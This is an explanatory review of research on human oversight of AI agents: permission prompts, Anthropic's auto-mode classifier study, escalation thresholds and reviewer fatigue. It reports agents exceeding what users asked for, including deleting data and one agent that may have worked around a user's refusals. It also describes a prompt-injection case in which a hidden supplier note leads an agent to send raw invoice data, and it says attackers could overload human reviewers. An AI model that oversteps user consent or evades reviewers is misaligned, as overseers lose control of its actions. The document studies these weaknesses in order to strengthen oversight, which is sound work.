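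No developer has published a test of how well its staff catch dangerous cases among these flags, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic's study with 1,053 testers covered people answering permission prompts, which is a different job. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout agents' work and measuring what share gets past both the monitors and the people. They warn that the results would probably look too good, since reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

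*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends planting errors, including replays of near misses, which should resemble real dangers more closely than invented errors do. It proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer at each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. It also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people to keep their skills up. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they have to step in. The proposals are sensible, but the right workload limit for reviewing agents' logs has not yet been measured.

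### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. A separate article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

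The law also names automation bias and says that overseers must be able to remain aware of it. Awareness is a weak safeguard if reviewers miss dangers because they stop searching early, since warnings may not make them search longer. Article 14 sets no minimum share of dangerous cases that reviewers must catch, so a provider could supply an override button and training materials without finding out whether anyone uses them well. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, the article generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check is useful because it is independent of the first.

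These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

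## How people answer approval requests from AI agents

A developer who uses a coding agent has to judge its requests while trying to get their own work done. The agent waits for each answer, so approving a request quickly gets the work moving sooner than reading it carefully. In the largest experiment so far, people approved most dangerous commands even early in a session. This doesn't fit the idea of approval fatigue, in which people start out careful but stop examining requests after many routine ones.

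### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran the experiment to compare people with auto mode, a setting of Claude Code in which a classifier takes over most approvals. The classifier is a language model that checks proposed actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In the design Anthropic first described, it reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to approve an action. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since August 2026.

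A research vendor supplied the 1,053 testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

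Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, and that people blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | **937** | **116** | **1,053** |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). If their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too. Having a person check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

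Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands, so it's uncertain how well they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they rejected 3% of the harmless commands, about the rate at which Claude Code users reject prompts in general, their d′, a measure of this ability, would be about 0.8. That would mean they had some ability to tell the two apart, but needed far more evidence than was sensible before rejecting a command.

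### Fatigue and other causes

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Habituation could explain the decline, and so could the prevalence effect, since testers had by then seen a long run of harmless prompts. They may also have been in a hurry to finish.

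Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. Only long sessions have a 50th prompt, and the people in them may differ from other testers. People who approve everything instantly also get through more prompts in an hour than people who read each one. They could therefore be overrepresented among the late prompts, and the blocking rate would fall even if nobody became less careful. Giving every tester the same number of prompts and randomly placing the dangerous one would solve this problem.

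Fatigue can't explain why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early on, even if it caused the whole decline. They may already have been used to such prompts from other work, or may not have understood the commands. They also had good reason to approve everything and get on with the paid task, because the code wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study.

Developers working on their own projects have more at stake and know which files matter, so they may catch more than 13.6%. But in real use, dangerous commands are probably rarer than one per session, and often less obvious than commands chosen to be clearly dangerous. It's hard to tell which difference matters more.

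The test may also have favoured the classifier. Anthropic makes the product and ran the comparison, and dangerous commands unrelated to the user's request are relatively easy for software to identify. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

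Users have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they probably had little chance to use this advantage. Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough to be good evidence that the classifier is safer than inattentive clicking, though it is much weaker evidence that it is safer than a developer who carefully reads each command that affects a live database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

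### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. A plan uses ordinary language and describes something the user cares about, while a permission prompt may interrupt the user to show a line of code. However, users often have reasons to reject a plan that are unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different approach. The higher rejection rate therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they notice more dangers in them.

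An earlier Anthropic post reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether that figure and the later 97% cover the same kinds of users and requests, so the rise isn't evidence that users became less careful.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). Anthropic's figures can be read in two ways, but either way, at least about half of these users had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

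These settings make the 97% figure harder to interpret. Allow-rules remove many routine prompts, so the remaining ones should deserve more scrutiny on average. Users who turn off the checks don't answer any prompts, so the figure leaves out some of the people least willing to review them.

From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity rating of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

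This comparison is less informative than it looks because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, ten of which involve serious harm, and the safety systems flag all ten. If they also flag 149 harmless sessions with manual approval, 10 of the 159 flagged sessions (6.3%) are harmful. If they flag 407 harmless sessions in auto mode, 10 of 417 (2.4%) are harmful. Auto mode then looks much safer, although serious harm is equally common in both modes. Something like this could happen if auto mode sessions involve more actions, or if the safety systems flag sessions in which the classifier stopped an attempt before it did any harm.

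Users also chose their mode, and those working on sensitive systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there are more serious, as Anthropic's advice suggests. If the model that graded the sessions overlooks the same dangers as the classifier, it will miss some of the harm that auto mode allowed. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions or a margin of error for the comparison. A better test would randomly assign willing users to a mode and count serious harm across all of their sessions, flagged or not.

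### Approving more and interrupting more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

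Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but people may be stopping the agent no more often than before. Users with manual approval can stop it by rejecting a prompt, while users without it have to interrupt, so interruptions would rise as people turned off approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

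According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, so these results aren't evidence that people were mainly watching for danger. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

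Independent data suggest that people correct the agent mostly after it has finished. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of the time, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. A late correction can usually fix a bad edit, because developers can restore the earlier version of the file, but it can't undo an email the agent has already sent.

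### What practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check which file the request names | 31.8% |
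| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

These answers are hard to reconcile with a blocking rate of 13.6%. People may read less carefully than they believe, or they may read carefully and still fail to recognise a dangerous command. Developers with strong views about permissions may also have been more likely to join the survey.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and the interviews suggest that the number of requests was one reason. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. People also checked requests less carefully when they faced deadlines.

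About three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said they look harder at unexpected requests. This is sensible if people can recognise such requests at a glance, but it works less well when a harmless-looking command has a harmful effect, or when the danger lies in reading something rather than changing it. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, but 61.7% said they would never let an agent access sensitive data. Both findings apply when an agent asks to read a password file, because the request is for read-only access to sensitive data.

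People may also find requests harder to understand as supervision becomes more tiring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. The survey can't show which causes which, since people who understand less of an agent's work may find supervising it more tiring.

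Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as evidence of what the user wants, because users may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline. If a developer approves 30 requests without reading them, a system that learns permissions from past clicks could learn to stop requesting approval for kinds of action the developer never considered.

Rejections can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had complied with his refusals or found a way around them. A developer who refuses to let an agent read a password file may object only to that command or to any approach that requires the password. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users say which they mean.

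### Showing the consequences of a request

Even a careful reader can approve a dangerous request if the prompt leaves out what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note, and they lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instructions.

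To test whether better prompts would help, the researchers divided 80 volunteers among four prompt designs. The first briefly described the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of every earlier step. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined effect in one place, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not say whether this broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer decided on six unsafe requests and six harmless ones. The d′ row in the table is estimated from the pooled approval rates.

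| | Plain prompt | Exact details | Full log | Consequence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Volunteers who were given more information were better at telling the two kinds of request apart, and also more cautious. They rejected 14% of harmless requests with the consequence statement, compared with 8% with the plain prompt.

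Most of the improvement came from giving people the information in any form. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and another 8.3 points lower with the consequence statement. After the researchers adjusted for features of the tasks, the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people per design, the experiment was too small to show whether organising the facts works better than listing them. The statement does seem to save about five seconds per decision compared with the log.

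Both of the more informative designs took at least twice as long to answer as the plain prompt and raised the workload score by more than half. At the median times, someone who answers 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes reviewing them with plain prompts, 55 with consequence statements and 64 with logs. Few developers would accept an extra half-hour a day, so a detailed prompt makes most sense for the small share of requests with serious consequences.

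The statement also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved seven of 30 such unsafe requests with the log and seven of 30 with the statement. One sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

The conditions favoured careful reviewing. Half of the requests were unsafe, and the volunteers had only 12 to judge and no other work to do. Even with the plain prompt, they rejected 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers blocked. They would probably reject a smaller share if unsafe requests were rare, because of the prevalence effect. People might also start to skim consequence statements after seeing hundreds of harmless ones.

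A consequence statement is also only as accurate as the software that produces it. The experiment used correct statements. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software, which tracks where the data in each file came from, detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. An incorrect statement could make people more confident in a dangerous request than a plain prompt would.

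When the same software blocked violations itself, runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one of the two agents tested. Completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting software block clear violations and asking people only about cases where it lacks evidence. This would use people's time better, but those cases may be the hardest to judge.

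### Rules that users write in advance

Standing rules about what an agent may do could spare people from deciding the same thing repeatedly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested such rules on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over one day. Eleven actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

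One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, a model automatically allowed eight necessary actions, and people decided on the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. People in the third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

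| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote rules blocked fewer excessive actions than either of the other groups, but only the difference from the group asked to approve every action remained statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the random assignment, but the results were similar among the 94 people who joined before that.

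The rules had little effect because most of them postponed the decision until the assistant asked. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why this group approved more when asked. Part of the difference comes from selection, since people who strongly objected to a kind of action could choose "never" and would not see a prompt for it. Selection can't explain all of it, because even when actions blocked by "never" rules are counted as refusals, 60% of excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. People who had written rules may have assumed that any remaining requests were acceptable, but Yan's experiment didn't test this.

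Approving an excessive action wasn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. The approvals are more worrying where people had said beforehand that the assistant should never take such an action on its own. In the group with rules, people were later asked about 56 actions of this kind and approved 24. Some may have changed their minds after seeing the details, while others may have approved without considering them.

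The four categories were also too broad for some decisions. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride. This breadth doesn't explain the choices about private information, because every action of that kind in the simulation was excessive and a "never" rule would have blocked nothing useful. Only ten of 35 people chose that rule. People couldn't know what the assistant would ask for, so keeping the decision open was reasonable, but it protected only those who later decided carefully.

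### When the classifier hands a decision back

When auto mode's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, or stops if no user is present.

The fallback should rarely happen by chance. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, it would take about 5,000 actions on average to produce 20 mistaken blocks, and three unrelated mistakes in a row would be extremely unlikely. But mistakes cluster, because an agent may retry nearly the same harmless action after each block. A fallback therefore suggests that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier has misinterpreted the task.

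A single block is much weaker evidence of danger. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, reports at least one block in about 10% of sessions, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, mistaken blocks alone would affect about 10% of sessions if each session had only 26 actions.

A person who takes over after a fallback must decide whether to approve actions that the classifier has flagged as dangerous. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked (85%). If users answered fallback prompts the same way, they would approve most of the flagged actions. They may be more careful because these prompts are rare and follow repeated blocks, but Anthropic has not published data on how they respond.

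Yan's experiment gives some reason for doubt. The model picked out every excessive action, and participants were told that the assistant would ask when it was unsure. Seven of their ten prompts were about excessive actions, compared with seven of 18 for people who were asked about every action. They still approved 46% of the excessive actions, no fewer than the other group. Prompts after a fallback should therefore at least state what the classifier blocked and why, instead of looking like ordinary permission requests.

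### Actions, plans and standing rules

A user can approve an agent's actions one at a time, agree to a plan or set rules in advance.

| | Single action | Plan | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the person decides | During the work | Before the work | Before many pieces of work |
| What the decision covers | One exact action | The general approach | Every later action of a certain kind |
| How often people say no | 3% of Claude Code prompts | 39% of Claude Code plans | 16 of 140 rules in Yan's test |
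| Main weakness | Frequent interruptions | The agent can depart from the plan | The rule may not fit later cases |

The three rejection rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods by safety. None of these experiments compared how many dangers people catch in plans and in single actions. Researchers could test this by putting the same danger, such as deleting a shared database, in either a plan or a later command and measuring how many people stop it.

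Approving a plan takes little time and lets people correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but it can't replace checks on later actions. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a good plan to send summary totals, and the hidden instructions would still have changed what the agent did. Software could compare each later action with the approved plan and ask the user only when they conflict.

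Standing rules work best when the answer hardly depends on the circumstances. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% of practitioners said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a computer. They could make this a standing rule so that they don't have to decide in a hurry. Auto mode has a similar rule against sending secrets or private code outside the organisation, and a user who wants to do so has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

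Broad "allow" rules are risky because users lose the chance to notice an unusual case and may forget the rules exist. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, new sessions started without earlier permissions, but reopened sessions kept theirs. A user who reopens a session weeks later may not remember what the agent can do without asking. An expiry date or a visible list of active permissions would reduce this problem.

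An organisation that relies on human approval also needs to check whether its own staff examine requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how quickly people approve, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice planted errors that the system would block before they could cause harm. If staff approve nearly all of the planted errors, the agent is in practice working without human approval, even if company policy requires it.

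## Deciding when and how often an AI should escalate

Every escalation takes a person's time, and it prevents harm only if the agent was about to make a mistake and the person notices. An agent must therefore weigh how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm a mistake would do and how good the review will be. Researchers developed a way to do this for software assistants long before language models.

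### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user whether they wanted one, or do nothing.

The system chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For acting, this is

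p × u(act, help wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, help not wanted),

where u is the value of an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. The values in this table are invented.

| | User wants help | User doesn't want help |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

With these values, the assistant should do nothing when p is below 22%, ask when it is between 22% and 89%, and act when it is above 89%. If the user is busy, so that asking is worth 0.2 less in both columns, the assistant should ask only when p is between 44% and 67%. LookOut let users set the values or the two thresholds.

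### A threshold for escalation

LookOut could safely do nothing, because the user could always open the calendar. An agent in the middle of a task often has only two options, to act or to escalate. Suppose its proposed action has a probability p of being right, a review costs c and a mistake costs w. Acting then costs (1 − p) × w on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, escalating costs c, so the agent should escalate when

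p < 1 − c/w.

If a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review, the agent should escalate unless it is at least 98% likely to be right. If a mistake costs only four times as much, the threshold is 75%.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this threshold and tests how eight language models behave. In the four main tasks, the models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. The prompt gave the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for similar cases. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The paper estimates the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. The last column of the table shows the cost ratio that would justify switching from escalating to acting at that accuracy, calculated by applying the formula in reverse.

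| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | No ratio fits |

For the two models in the last row, the researchers' fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy. None of these thresholds is wrong, because the prompts didn't include any costs. But a company that replaces one model with another could receive far more or far fewer escalations without changing its instructions. A model's size didn't predict its threshold.

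The researchers then told two models that a mistake is four times as bad as escalating. This raised the share of cases in which GPT-5-mini made the better choice by that standard from 65% to 76%, but Qwen3.5-9B's share rose only from 62% to 64%. When the models also reasoned for longer before answering, the shares rose to 87% and 79%.

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation brought its score to almost 100%, even on a task left out of the training. This mostly shows that the model could do the arithmetic, because the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made up its own and its score fell to about 84%.

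In real use, an agent usually has to estimate its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred these estimates from how often the models escalated when the prompt gave no accuracy figure. The estimates were too high in 66% of 304 combinations of model and type of case. If an agent with a threshold of 98% overestimates its accuracy by ten points, it will act when it is only 88% likely to be right. Acting then costs, on average, six times as much as a review.

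A model can estimate its overall accuracy well and still be far off on particular types of case. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. All eight models tested are older than today's leading ones, so these figures may not apply to newer models. A company can run the same test on the model it plans to use.

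### A reviewer who misses mistakes

The simple threshold assumes a perfect reviewer. Suppose instead that the reviewer catches only a share r of mistakes but never rejects a good action. Escalating then costs c for the review plus (1 − p) × (1 − r) × w for the mistakes that get through. This is cheaper than acting when

p < 1 − c/(r × w).

The table assumes that a mistake costs 50 times as much as a review. Its last column gives the average cost of escalating an action that is 80% likely to be right. Taking that action without review would cost 10c on average.

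| Share of mistakes caught | Escalate when p is below | Cost of escalating at p = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 1c |
| 50% | 0.96 | 6c |
| 13.6% | 0.85 | 9.6c |
| 5% | 0.60 | 10.5c |

The two lowest catch rates come from Anthropic's testers: their overall rate and their rate after 50 or more prompts. The calculation is only an illustration, because the cost ratio is invented and the testers were judging clearly dangerous commands in a study, whereas an agent would escalate uncertain actions.

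In the last row, an agent that is 80% likely to be right should act rather than escalate, although acting is no safer and still costs 10c on average. Escalating is almost worthless here because it takes the reviewer's time and 95% of the mistakes still go ahead. The threshold only shows which of these two options has the lower average cost, and both may be unacceptable. If leaving the action undone costs 5c, that is better than either. A low catch rate is therefore a reason to improve the review or block the action rather than give the agent more freedom.

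Real reviewers also reject some good actions. If they reject a share f of them and each wrong rejection costs g, a review is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × r × w > c + p × f × g.

The calculation changes again if the person or system that receives the task does it from scratch instead of approving or rejecting the agent's proposal. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a small language model that can hand a question to a stronger one, which answers correctly with probability q. Once the small model has finished reasoning, it should hand the question over if its chance of being right is below q − c/w, where c is now the cost of handing over.

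With q at 90% and the same cost ratio, the threshold is 0.88. For a reviewer who catches 90% of mistakes and never rejects a good action, it would be about 0.98. The threshold is lower for a stronger model that starts again because it can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Before the small model has finished, the threshold for this comparison is higher, because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining reasoning. But waiting can reveal more about whether the small model will succeed, so handing over as soon as its chances look poor isn't always best.

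### A reviewer who gets tired

In these formulas, r stays the same however many cases the reviewer sees. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches less as the number of reviews, ℓ, increases:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before their reliability starts to fall. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The share they catch then falls to half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards.

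The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. A language model or a fixed rule gave each action a risk score, and the system escalated actions that scored above a threshold to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at the best rate | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
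|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating every action let more dangerous ones through because the harmless ones used up the reviewer's attention. The best rates were still well above the reviewer's capacity. At 64%, the reviewer sees 80 actions, even if they start to tire after ten. Exceeding capacity helps because, in this model, a tired reviewer still catches a fifth of dangerous actions, and nobody catches any that the system doesn't escalate.

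These percentages aren't evidence about real people, because Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. A curve that falls this steeply is likely to put the best rate below 100%. The simulated reviewer also started out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers, and never recovered after a break.

It was also unclear which actions were dangerous. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than that. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous by Turan's own labels, so the best escalation rate could be very different in a workplace where danger is rare.

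The simulation is still useful because it shows an effect that the simple threshold leaves out. If reviewers tire, each escalation makes later reviews less reliable. Under Turan's curve, one more review just before the decline starts lowers the catch rate of each of the next 40 reviews by two percentage points. If 5% of those cases are mistakes and each missed mistake costs 50c, the extra harm is 40 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 50c = 2c. This raises the total cost of the escalation from c to 3c and lowers the threshold for escalating to a reviewer who is still fresh from 0.98 to 0.94.

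An attacker could also try to overload reviewers, which is another reason not to escalate harmless actions. Whether escalating less would make real systems safer depends on how quickly reviewers tire. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning reviewers different numbers of harmless cases and planting the same dangerous ones among them.

### Placing checks in a long task

Agents often carry out many steps, and a mistake in one can spoil everything after it. If the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo most of the task, but checking after every step can take longer than doing the work by hand. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the best intermediate points for the user to check.

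In a first observational study, eight people supervised agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. They usually followed the same sequence. They *confirmed* whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, *diagnosed* the problem by going through the steps from the start. They then *corrected* the agent and waited while it *redid* the work from the wrong step onwards.

The model calculates the expected time for this sequence. Let i be the last step the user has verified and j the step after which they will next check. If every step takes equally long to diagnose and to redo, the expected time to finish the task is

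T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(i, j) × T*(j) + Σ Q(i, m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + T*(m − 1)],

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i, j) is the chance that all the steps since the last check are right, and Q(i, m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. T* is the expected time from a given step if the system chooses the best later checks, and it is zero once the user has verified the last step.

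The first term is the time for the check. The second covers the case where everything is right and the agent continues from step j. The sum covers each step m where the first mistake could be. In each case, the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes the steps from m to j. The user has then verified only the steps before m, so the calculation continues from m − 1.

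Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, whose chances of success are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, diagnosing one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The example leaves out the time to explain a correction because the user has to correct every mistake at some point, so that time doesn't affect where the checks should go.

The system works backwards from the end. Once the user has verified step 2, the best next check is after step 5, and the expected remaining time is 3.2 units. If the user has verified only step 1, the best next check is after step 3, and the expected remaining time is 5.5 units. From the start, the best first check is after step 2, where three things can happen.

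| What the check after step 2 finds | Chance | Time to diagnose and redo | Expected time after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps are right | 49% | 0 | 3.2 |
| Step 1 is wrong | 30% | 3 | 7.5 |
| Step 1 is right, step 2 is wrong | 21% | 3 | 5.5 |

Weighting these times by their probabilities and adding one unit for the check gives about 7.5 units in total. The same figure appears in the second row because the user is back at the start if step 1 is wrong. The task would take 9.0 units on average with a check after every step and 9.7 with a check only at the end.

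An early check is useful here because the steps most likely to go wrong come early. Better agents need fewer checks. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model placed checks after almost every step when each step had a 70% chance of success or less, but only one check, at the end, when each step had a 99% chance.

Zhou and colleagues tested the approach with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that were shopping, editing images or playing a cooking game. Each participant did every kind of task once with the model's checks and once with a single check at the end. The model's checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

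The extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they made the task take 4.5% longer when it came late. The comparison appears to cover only tasks in which the agent made a mistake. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would have no mistakes, and extra checks would only slow those down.

The experiment shows that checks during a task can help. It doesn't show that the model's exact placement of them matters much, because no group of participants had checks at other points in the task. In a simulation, random placement took only slightly longer than the model's schedule, as long as the average number of checks was right.

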